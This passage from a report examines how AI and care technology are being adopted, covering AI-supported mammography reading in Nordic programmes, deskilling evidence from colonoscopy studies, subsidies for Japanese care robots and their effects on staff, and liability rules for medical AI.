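| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, a drop from two per mammogram to about 1.1, so roughly nine in ten women had one reader. Reading time probably fell by less, because the readings cut were of the images least likely to show cancer.

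Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They help show whether finding more cancers at screening benefits patients, since some cancers would never have caused harm. If the extra cancers found were dangerous, fewer should turn up between screenings. The interval cancer rate fell by 12%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

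The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Software-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, or that never needed treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European Cancer Prevention Organization panel considers a sign of real benefit. The case for saving radiologists' time is stronger, because it only requires AI-supported reading to be about as safe as reading by two radiologists.

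### Which programmes have changed their reading rules?

Some breast-screening programmes that were short of radiologists adopted AI without waiting for the MASAI trial to finish. The Danish programme had trouble recruiting radiologists, according to *The future of AI in breast screening* (Caffrey, 2026). In November 2021, while MASAI was still recruiting, Denmark's Capital Region let AI act as the first of two readers for some low-risk mammograms, and in May 2022 it extended this to all of them (Vejborg, 2026). A radiologist still makes every decision, and two radiologists read each of the remaining mammograms.

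The Swedish region of Värmland moved to single reading of low-risk images in 2022. Staff called the shortage of breast radiologists the biggest reason, according to the software supplier Sectra, which has an interest in that explanation. Radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran's Hospital in Stockholm had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog before the hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI, according to Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist*. Shortages seem to have sped up adoption in both cases, because the tool removed whole readings.

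More Swedish regions have followed. Sjödin (2025) listed Skåne, Halland and Jämtland among those planning to introduce AI-supported mammography. According to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, several regions were using it by early 2026. Caffrey's interview with Gerald Lip, who led a Scottish evaluation of AI in breast screening, describes Sweden as about to switch to one radiologist plus AI.

The UK has far fewer radiologists than Sweden, 10.3 per 100,000 people compared with 27, but has been slower to adopt AI. Its National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the NHS breast programme (Times Higher Education, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*). The NHS is instead running a trial with 30 sites and nearly 700,000 women (AuntMinnieEurope, *Major AI breast cancer trial set to begin in England*). The trial should take three years. Norway is also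 testing AI, while New Zealand began buying it in 2026 (B2B News, 2026). Germany's programme has introduced AI nationwide but requires two independent radiologists (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

Whether AI saves work depends on how a screening programme divides the reading between AI and radiologists. In Lip's evaluation, two radiologists read the mammograms of about 11,000 women, and AI then checked the ones they had passed as normal. It flagged about 1,000 women for another look. Radiologists recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers, but the extra checks added to their work. American programmes usually have only one reader, so AI can't save work there by replacing a second reading.

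### Could AI make the shortage worse by eroding skills?

A hospital that uses AI to cover for missing staff could have a bigger problem later if its doctors become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The drop remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

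The study does not show that AI caused the fall in detection. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients differed before and after AI arrived. It also did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

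A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped. The difference between the first and last of these figures was not significant once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics.

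The Norwegian results make a large, rapid loss among experienced doctors unlikely. The uncertainty range for that group excludes a drop as large as the Polish one, although the two studies used different AI products and counted different growths. The trial provides weaker evidence about beginners, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Neither study followed doctors who trained with AI from the start, and these doctors may be most at risk.

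Budzyń, Yuichi Mori (who also worked on the Norwegian trial) and a colleague have since described the Polish study as a way to generate hypotheses, in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, which need not be harmful, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Such practice takes time, so it would be hardest to arrange in the departments that rely most on AI.

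In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of American doctors were concerned about losing skills, and concern was highest among those with ten years or less in practice. But 70% also saw AI as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout.

### What professional bodies have asked for

Professional bodies have mostly asked for more staff and more control over how hospitals use AI. In the American survey, 85% of doctors said they want hospitals to consult them or involve them directly in decisions about adopting it. The Royal College of Radiologists wants radiologists to lead the introduction of AI and hospitals to avoid tools not proven to improve care. It also asks for money to help hospitals choose and install good tools, and for national training in their use. Insisting on proof would slow adoption, while the money and training should speed it up.

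The College wants the government to end recruitment freezes and increase training places, and does not treat AI as a substitute for hiring. According to modelling it commissioned, 10% more training places would halve the shortfall and save £100 million after ten years, compared with relying on outsourcing and overtime. The estimate assumes that productivity also rises by 1.9% a year, so it already includes some of the gains that AI might bring.

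The College wants more spending on AI for administrative work, such as drafting reports. Only 11% of departments use AI for that, and 24% of them said it had reduced their workload, the highest share for any use. But 11% is probably fewer than 20 departments, so the 24% represents the opinions of about four department heads.

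## How far have subsidies brought robots into elder care?

Elder care is short of staff, as radiology is, but it pays much less and far more of the work is physical. Japan has subsidised care robots since 2013. By 2017 about a quarter of Japanese nursing homes had at least one, and purchase subsidies probably account for about a third of that adoption. Most adopters had monitors that alert staff when a resident has got out of bed or fallen. Machines that lift residents or keep them company have spread much less, partly because they often take more staff time than they save.

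### How Japan pays for care

Under Japan's public long-term care insurance, which began in 2000, local officials assess how much help each person needs and the national government sets the price of each service, so a nursing home can't charge more for better care. The law requires homes that provide the core residential services to be non-profit. These homes also have few empty beds to fill. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) puts occupancy at about 97% for homes where people usually stay for the rest of their lives and 90% for those offering a few months of rehabilitation. A home that buys a robot can therefore earn little extra from it, and has to recover the cost by spending less, mostly on staff.

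Staffing rules limit those savings less than one might expect. Homes must employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. In 2017 long-stay homes averaged one for every 1.2 residents, about two and a half times the minimum. The real margin is smaller, because that average is a headcount that includes part-time workers, and homes need staff on duty at night.

Care workers in Japan earned an average of 965 yen (about $9.65) an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen, and fixed fees leave nursing homes little room to pay more. *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a care technology briefing from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, counts 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and estimates that Japan will need 2.72 million by 2040. The Welfare and Medical Service Agency (2026), a public lender to care providers, surveyed 935 nursing homes, and 64% said they were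 short of staff, down from 69% a year earlier. But the homes with a shortage lacked an average of 5.5 workers, up from 3.6.

The best reason for a home to buy robots may therefore be to keep staff by making the job more bearable. In one ministry survey, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave back pain as a reason.

### What the subsidies paid for

From 2013 Japan's health and economy ministries chose priority tasks for care robots, such as lifting, toileting and monitoring, and subsidised companies that designed devices for them. The anthropologist James Wright, who has studied Japan's care robots, estimates that the national government had spent well over $300 million on this research by 2018. Subsidies for buyers began in 2015, when the government gave prefectures money for improving care and let them spend some of it on robots. In 2017 a prefecture typically paid half the price of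 each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

That limit suited cheap devices. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* (Nguyen and Saito, 2025) lists a monitoring mat at 178,000 yen, and half of that price is below the limit. It also lists two machines for moving people out of bed, at 980,000 and 998,000 yen. The subsidy would have covered only about a tenth of the price of either machine, and the rest of the cheaper one's price equals about 900 hours of a care worker's pay. The government has since raised the limit, to as much as 1 million yen for lifting and bathing devices.

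The purchase subsidies were also small in total. In 2017 prefectures planned to subsidise an average of 0.21 robots per nursing home. At 100,000 yen per robot, that is about 21,000 yen (roughly $200) per home, whereas HITECH paid American hospitals millions of dollars each. Japan's programme gave ample funding to companies developing robots but little to homes buying them.

The share of nursing homes in a national survey that reported using a robot still rose, from 17.6% in 2016 to 26% in 2017. Different homes answer each year, and only about half of those asked reply, so part of the increase could be chance. The table shows which types of robot the 857 homes in the 2017 sample had bought, and a home could have more than one type.

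| Type of robot | Share of nursing homes, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.0% |
| Bed and fall monitors | 14.9% |
| Lifting aids | 7.7% |
| Mobility, toileting and bathing aids | 5.3% |
| Communication robots | 2.8% |

Eggleston and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough idea of how much of this adoption the subsidies caused. Each additional subsidised robot planned per home was associated with a rise of about 43 percentage points in the share of homes with a robot. Homes averaged 0.21 such robots, which implies a rise of 9 points, about a third of the 26%. This assumes that prefectures with generous subsidies would otherwise have had the same adoption as the rest, and that the effect is proportional to the number of subsidised robots planned.

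More recent figures vary considerably between surveys. Tosaka, Funada and Goto, in a 2026 study, pooled three years of the same national survey and found that 26.7% of 4,688 residential care providers had a robot. Because they included more kinds of provider, this doesn't show that adoption among nursing homes had stalled, but it isn't evidence of rapid growth either. A health ministry survey in 2022 found that about 30% of residential providers had monitors and about 10% had lifting devices. If these figures are comparable with those for 2017, the share of providers with monitors roughly doubled in five years, while the share with lifting devices barely changed.

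### What counts as a robot

The economy ministry defines a care robot as a device that senses information, makes a decision and takes a physical action. The label covers much more than most people would call a robot. A bed monitor qualifies although it only sends alerts. Nguyen and Saito's list of devices includes a toilet that heat-seals waste in a bag. In *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, Yoshimi, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested a motorised bed, half of which detaches to become a wheelchair. They acknowledge that it doesn't operate autonomously, but class it as a robot because Japan also counts wearable lifting suits as robots.

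A narrower definition lowers the 26% in 2017 to at most 13%, the share of homes with lifting aids plus the share with mobility, toileting or bathing aids. A broader definition can nearly triple the share. Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, a survey from late 2025, found that 27.6% of care providers had introduced care robots at least in part, while 73.8% had introduced either robots or information technology, such as software for care records. Only 17% of providers replied, and those with new equipment may have been more likely to answer.

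Adoption also depends on the type of provider. In a 2019 national survey that also covered day centres and home-visit services, only about 10% of more than 9,000 providers had introduced a robot. Home-visit workers have little use for a bed monitor built for a ward.

Homes with robots tend to be those that were already well organised. In Tosaka and colleagues' analysis, the odds of having a robot were about three times as high for providers that also used information technology, and 1.6 times as high for those with a manager responsible for employment conditions. The odds fell by about 5% for each extra year in the average age of the care workers. Larger providers also adopted more. In the 2017 data, homes trying to keep staff by raising wages were more likely to have robots. Other homes may not have the money. *Determinants of Employing Foreign Workers and Introducing Robots* (Kato, 2025)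 used 2019 data on more than 8,000 care offices, many of which said their budgets were too small to do either.

### What happened to staff

Comparing homes with and without robots doesn't show how robots affect staffing, because larger and better-run homes buy more of them. Eggleston and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects a home's staffing only by affecting whether it buys robots. They used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per home. Prefectures that offered subsidies had similar populations and labour markets to those that didn't, so the researchers attributed the staffing differences associated with subsidies to robots.

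On that basis, robots increased the number of care workers by about 28% and nurses by 39%. All of the increase came from non-regular staff, who work part-time or on temporary contracts. Robots also made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, a problem that roughly one-third of homes reported overall.

These effects look too large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, at a time when most robots were bed monitors. The estimate for non-regular care workers is 1.06 on a logarithmic scale, which is nearly a tripling, though the paper describes it as a doubling. Revenue did not grow faster at homes with robots, so it is hard to see how they could have paid for so many more hours of work. More likely, some homes hired several part-timers instead of one full-timer. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that this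 is possible, because the survey didn't record hours worked.

A subsidy lottery in one metropolitan prefecture provides a cleaner comparison, and the result points the other way. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* compares 72 facilities that won in 2021 with 128 that did not. Relative to the losers, the winners had about one fewer care worker that year, with an uncertainty range from almost no difference to 2.2 fewer, and the gap narrowed over the next two years. The share of part-time staff fell slightly more among the winners. This study did include data on weekly hours, which rose slightly more among the winners, but the estimate was imprecise. Some winners may not have used a robot, and some losers may have bought one anyway, so the measured effect may understate the effect of using robots.

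Neither study suggests that robots have replaced many care workers, or shows that a home can look after the same residents with fewer hours of work. Japan will need homes to do that if it can't recruit another half a million people. The smaller estimates are more believable. In a separate study by three of the same economists, doubling the number of monitors in a home was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people, according to their summary for the Cato Institute.

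Workers rate monitors moderately well. In a government survey, 42% of those who had used monitors said the devices reduced psychological strain, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often. Managers were more positive. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 of them in 2020, and 72% agreed that monitors relieved workers' mental stress. Differences in question wording may explain some of the gap, but managers may also overestimate how much their staff like the equipment that managers chose.

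### What happened to residents

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) followed nursing homes between 2020 and 2022 and found that those with more robots restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying in one position for too long. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls. Robots that help residents move about, however, were associated with more falls.

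Monitors could plausibly reduce the use of restraints. Staff sometimes restrain people who might fall while nobody is watching, and an alert when someone gets up removes part of the reason to do so. But the study shows a correlation, and homes that buy monitors may also be improving care in other ways. In the 2017 data, homes that bought robots were more likely to have a human resources manager, wheelchair lifts and special baths. Monitors probably do improve the quality of care, but it is uncertain by how much.

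### Why lifting robots and companion robots lag

Moving a resident from bed to wheelchair several times a day is hard on the back. A machine could reduce that strain, but it may be much slower. Yoshimi and colleagues found that a transfer with the detachable bed took 245 seconds, compared with 21 seconds when a physical therapist lifted a 27-kilogram practice doll by hand. The comparison is biased against the machine, because the doll weighed less than the resident and the 245 seconds included putting on her socks and shoes. But if the gap were that large, a home that moved ten residents six times a day would need almost four extra hours of work a day.

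The researchers stressed that the caregiver spent 7.9 times longer looking at the resident's face or talking to her when using the bed, but this is mostly because the transfer took 11 times as long. Contact took up a larger share of the time with the manual lift (36%) than with the bed (25%). Evidence from one resident, one caregiver and a doll can't settle the matter. Extra time with a resident is good for her, but somebody has to make up that time on a short-staffed shift. The bed makes more sense for a heavy resident who would otherwise need two people to lift them.

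During the fieldwork he describes in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright watched a Japanese care home try three robots. Care workers stopped using Hug, a wheeled lifting machine, after a few days because it was cumbersome and took too long to push from room to room. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that the residents would follow. Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch, was popular, but one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, and another kept trying to take off its fur. Wright concluded that the robots made more work for staff, who spent time moving, cleaning, operating and watching over the machines.

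This was one home trying a few products, so it doesn't show how likely failure is elsewhere. But Yoshimi and colleagues cite a report that about half of the facilities with robotic equipment were not using it effectively, which suggests Wright's home was not unusual. Counting the homes that own a lifting robot therefore overstates how many use one to lift people.

Training is part of the problem. Nguyen and Saito review a survey of 311 care facilities in which 52.1% had sliding boards, a simple aid for moving people, but only 2.7% had wearable lifting suits, and 63.1% lacked adequate manuals for their staff. Another survey, of 401 training courses, found that instructors often taught lifting methods that ignored workers' safety. At the college where Nguyen and Saito did their own study, the training rooms had none of the robots, so students tried them for 90 minutes at an exhibition hall.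 They liked not having to use force, but mentioned cost, discomfort and the risk of injury. Only seven students took part, because only seven had enrolled in a course with 25 places.

Companion robots have cheaper alternatives. In *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, staff compared the robotic seal with ordinary dolls and simpler robotic cats, and asked whether its benefits justified the cost, storage space, cleaning and charging. *Living with a robot at home* describes robots in Canadian care homes that let relatives make video calls and move around the room with the resident. The robots worked only when a relative was free to operate them and the internet connection held. Some residents may prefer a person. Research reviewed by Eggleston and colleagues suggests nursing staff accept help with heavy or indirect work but worry about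 robots taking over bathing, feeding and companionship.

A bed monitor avoids most of these difficulties because it stays under the mattress, needs no operator, and saves staff unnecessary trips to check on residents. The Japanese government has now begun to pay homes for using such devices as well as for buying them. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業*, the outline of a study of the 2024 changes to insurance fees, describes an extra payment for homes that install monitors or similar technology and keep improving how they work. Certain facilities with advanced practices may also run with slightly fewer staff. These changes give homes a continuing return, which the purchase subsidies did not.

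### England's telecare trial

England tested monitoring in people's own homes much more rigorously than Japan tested robots. In 2008 the Department of Health launched the Whole System Demonstrator, which included a randomised trial of telecare. Sensors detected falls, floods or an empty bed and were connected to a monitoring centre that could call for help. The trial covered 2,600 people with social care needs, and the researchers assigned whole general practices to telecare or usual care.

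Adam Steventon and colleagues reported in 2013 that 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the comparison group went into hospital over twelve months, a difference that was not statistically significant without adjustment. In another analysis, each additional year of healthy life cost an estimated £297,000, while the NHS normally pays up to about £30,000. One reason for the weak results may be that some people in the comparison group already had a simple alarm button, so the trial measured only what the extra sensors added.

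Before these results were available, the government began a campaign in early 2012 to bring telecare, and a related technology for monitoring chronic illness, to three million people. It cited encouraging early figures for the monitoring technology. The campaign fell far short of its target. Slow adoption was probably the right outcome here, as it was for Watson for Oncology, because the product had not been shown to be worth its price.

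Some people didn't want the equipment. Researchers interviewed 22 who had refused to join the trial or had dropped out. The interviewees worried about operating the devices and losing services they relied on. They also thought of themselves as coping and worried about being seen as ill and dependent, an objection that a subsidy can't do much about.

In England, 11% of large care providers used no care technology, compared with 40% of the smallest, according to The Care Home Environment's *More than a quarter of care providers do not use tech*. When asked what they needed, 82% wanted help with running costs and 67% with the initial purchase, which was all that Japan's early subsidies covered.

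### South Korea and China

South Korea has had public long-term care insurance since 2008 and faces a harder challenge than Japan. Yoon, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Analysis of Factors Influencing Acceptance of Care Robots*, cite projections that demand for care will rise from 1.06 million in 2023 to 2.62 million by 2043, while the supply of care workers will start to fall in the mid-2030s. In 2022, 62.9% of care workers were already 60 or over, according to *Changes in Technology Acceptance of Smart Care Beds Among Long-Term Care Workers*, so many of those lifting residents risk injury themselves.

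Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Latent Profiles and Predictors of Transfer-Assistive Robot Acceptance among Korean Care Workers*, surveyed 421 workers who move residents. About 53% were keen on lifting robots, 42% were anxious about them but moderately accepting, and 5% were unreceptive. Favorable attitudes don't guarantee continued use, though. In Japan, staff have welcomed a lifting machine and given it up within a week.

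South Korea's largest success so far is a much simpler product, the Hyodol companion doll. Local governments have given more than 10,000 of them to older people who live alone. The doll talks, reminds its owner to take medicine and alerts a social worker if nobody touches it for a long time. It needs no trained operator, and people use it at home rather than alongside busy care staff. The number of dolls handed out doesn't show how many people still talk to them a year later.

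China started later but is aiming for more capable machines. In June 2025 two ministries launched a pilot programme, due to run until 2027, that pairs robot makers with care providers to test products in homes and care facilities. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* that care robots in China were still mostly in small pilots. They interviewed 31 nursing assistants at five facilities in Chengdu in late 2025, and only four had used a robot at work or elsewhere.

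The assistants hoped that sensors, the devices Japanese homes have mostly bought, would replace room checks every two hours at night, which woke people who then couldn't get back to sleep. They also wanted help with lifting. But some worked 14 hours a day with four days off a month, which left no time to learn a new system. One assistant, who looked after seven or eight residents, expected managers to assign more once robots arrived, and asked, "So has my workload actually changed, and how would my pay change?" The assistants also didn't know who would be responsible if a robot hurt someone. At one facility, managers had fined a new worker and her trainer over a rule she hadn't yet learned.

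Humanoid robots could in principle avoid some of the problems of single-purpose machines, because one robot could walk to the resident and do several jobs. They are not yet generally available for this work. In early 2025, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid that can roll a person onto their side and help them put on socks. Its lead developer, Shigeki Sugano, expected it to reach care facilities around 2030 and cost at least 10 million yen, about ten times as much as the lifting machine that the care workers Wright studied abandoned. Trials of such robots will need to measure supervision time as well as tasks completed.

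### Records in American nursing homes

Without HITECH subsidies, American nursing homes adopted even electronic records, a more ordinary technology than robots, more slowly than hospitals did. Federal surveys found that 64% of the homes that provide skilled nursing had an electronic record system in 2016, when nearly all hospitals did. About three in ten of these homes exchanged patients' clinical information electronically with other organisations.

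The homes reached 64% without the payments, which suggests they had their own reasons to computerise. Since 1998 the government has required homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients to submit regular resident assessments electronically, which gave them a reason to buy at least some software. There was no similar push to share records, and most of the work of sharing falls on the sender, as it does between hospitals.

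In 2022 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, recommended paying nursing homes to adopt certified electronic records, as HITECH had paid hospitals. The Japanese figures suggest that this could also help care robots spread, since providers with information technology had about three times the odds of owning one. Good management probably explains part of that difference, but a monitor is also more useful when its alerts go straight into the record that the next shift will read.

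## How far do liability, approval and payment rules hold back medical AI?

Doctors, like the nursing assistants in Chengdu, worry about who would be responsible if a machine harmed a patient, but there is little evidence that this has kept many of them from using AI. In the United States, their use has grown quickly while the law has stayed unsettled. Payment rules have more clearly held back some products, because a clinic has little reason to buy equipment for a test that earns it too little. Regulatory approval matters most for software that diagnoses or treats. Ambient scribes and general chatbots mostly don't need it, which is one reason they spread first.

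### Who can be sued

A patient harmed after an AI-assisted decision can sue the clinician, the hospital or the software's developer. The usual claim against a clinician is malpractice, or professional negligence. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Courts use the standard of care to judge whether there was a breach. A surgeons' white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, defines this as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically negligent, because competent doctors also make diagnostic errors.

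A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it installs software without training anyone to use it. A developer can be sued for negligence, for selling a defective product or for misleading advertising.

Claims against developers have been hard to win in the United States, partly because courts have often declined to treat software as a product. Since a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, federal law has also blocked most state-law claims about devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, though few AI tools have gone through it. Some hospitals have also agreed by contract to cover the developer's legal losses. The liability framework that the American Medical Association (AMA) published in October 2026 targets these agreements (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

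Most of the legal risk stays with doctors and their employers. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only makes suggestions. According to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, Japan's health ministry took the same position in a 2018 notice that treats AI as a tool and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

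AI makes the standard of care less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. This should change as the tools spread. Once most competent radiologists use a particular tool, a radiologist who doesn't may have to justify that choice. Liability law makes early adopters nervous, but it could later push the remaining doctors to adopt AI.

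### The Alabama case

Few courts have ruled on whether the developer of medical software is liable for a patient's death. The best-known American decision is the Alabama Supreme Court's ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* in May 2023. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for a heart check because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner then gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition, and his widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

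The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The Supreme Court agreed that the negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because its licence left medical decisions to the clinic. The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for giving a 29-year-old a screening programme suited to people in their fifties. But the court revived the claim that HeartWise's advertising was fraudulent, because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on its website. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.

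The developer, HeartWise, defeated the negligence claim because its licence left final decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives this as the reason HeartWise escaped liability as a whole, but the court also accepted that HeartWise was responsible for having accurate screening rules, and the widow had not alleged that the rules were wrong. A developer whose software gives false results could therefore still lose a similar case. The decision is also weak guidance on modern AI, because HeartWise's software appears to have applied fixed rules written by a cardiologist.

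### A missed brain bleed, with and without an AI warning

Suppose a patient arrives with stroke symptoms, and a radiologist reads the brain scan as clear. But the patient has a brain bleed, treatment comes too late, and the family sues. The legal question is whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the bleed.

If the AI flagged the scan, the family's lawyer can show that the radiologist overruled a warning. The defence then has to explain why that was reasonable, for instance because most of the software's warnings are false alarms. If the AI also missed the bleed, the defence can argue that it was hard to see. That argument has limits, since the law compares the radiologist with other radiologists and the software may be bad at finding bleeds.

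In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how ordinary people would judge such cases. They gave 652 people a short account of the missed brain bleed and 682 people one of a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

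| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were much less forgiving when the radiologist had overruled an AI warning. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it helped the radiologist little unless participants also knew that the AI was rarely wrong. Knowing the AI's error rates mattered more in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is nearly perfect until told otherwise, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

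These results don't show that AI increases a radiologist's total legal risk, because every version of the story starts with a missed abnormality, and a good tool also prevents some misses. Suppose a department without AI misses 100 bleeds, and jurors would side with the patient in 56 of them. If AI flagged every bleed that radiologists still missed, jurors would side with the patient in 73% of those cases. The department would then lose fewer cases if AI prevented more than about 23 of the 100 misses, or about 17 for cancer. These figures assume that patients would be just as likely to sue, which may be optimistic if the warning is in their records.

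The participants also read a short description, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so the figures are more useful for showing which facts make a radiologist look careless than for predicting verdicts.

### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up study suggests that radiologists can reduce this risk by reading a scan both before and after they see the AI result. Bernstein's team gave 282 people the same brain bleed case, in which AI flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

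The safer-looking method takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, and each practice would have to weigh the extra time against the lower risk. The English chest X-ray programme already required staff to interpret images before checking the AI's reading. A hospital that bought AI to save radiologists' time could lose much of the saving this way, so liability can reduce a tool's value without stopping anyone from buying it.

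Radiologists can also protect themselves by agreeing with the software. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird said. He expects this to lead to extra tests, which cost money and worry patients. If half of a tool's flags are false alarms and a department follows up every flag, half of the follow-up tests will be unnecessary.

### Is it safer to follow AI advice?

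Experiments on treatment decisions also find that people judge doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice than for accepting it, at least when the advice is standard. Legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following non-standard AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected a standard or non-standard treatment recommendation from AI, and whose patient was then harmed.

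*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and added German adults and doctors. Germany is a useful comparison because its judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side. The case concerned the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

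American participants gave an average rating of 5.45 when the doctor accepted a standard recommendation and 4.74 when the doctor rejected one. German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31. When AI recommended a non-standard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. The doctor who followed unusual advice therefore got no extra blame, contrary to what the scholars had expected.

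The study has some weaknesses. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 2,291 American participants from the analysis, under rules they had set in advance. The 248 German doctors came from academic hospitals and may be more comfortable with AI than court-appointed experts. Tacconelli and colleagues also point out that they studied doctors whose hospital already had the software, so the results don't show whether a hospital should buy it.

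That difference probably explains why the two sets of experiments seem to have opposite implications. A doctor who already has AI is usually safer following it. But a radiologist who misses something looks worse if AI flagged it than if the hospital had no AI, so a cautious department could still prefer not to install the software.

### Does fear of lawsuits change adoption?

Doctors say that liability worries them. In a statement on the White House's AI Action Plan, the AMA wrote that such concerns "create hesitation around adoption". In surveys cited by *Radiologist burnout*, more than half of American breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Among European radiologists, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for AI's mistakes, and 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

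None of this measures whether doctors who worry about liability use AI less. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found only three studies on malpractice and four on liability, and warned that their results might not apply elsewhere. The AMA's claim is an opinion from an organisation that wants its members to have less liability, though it may well be right.

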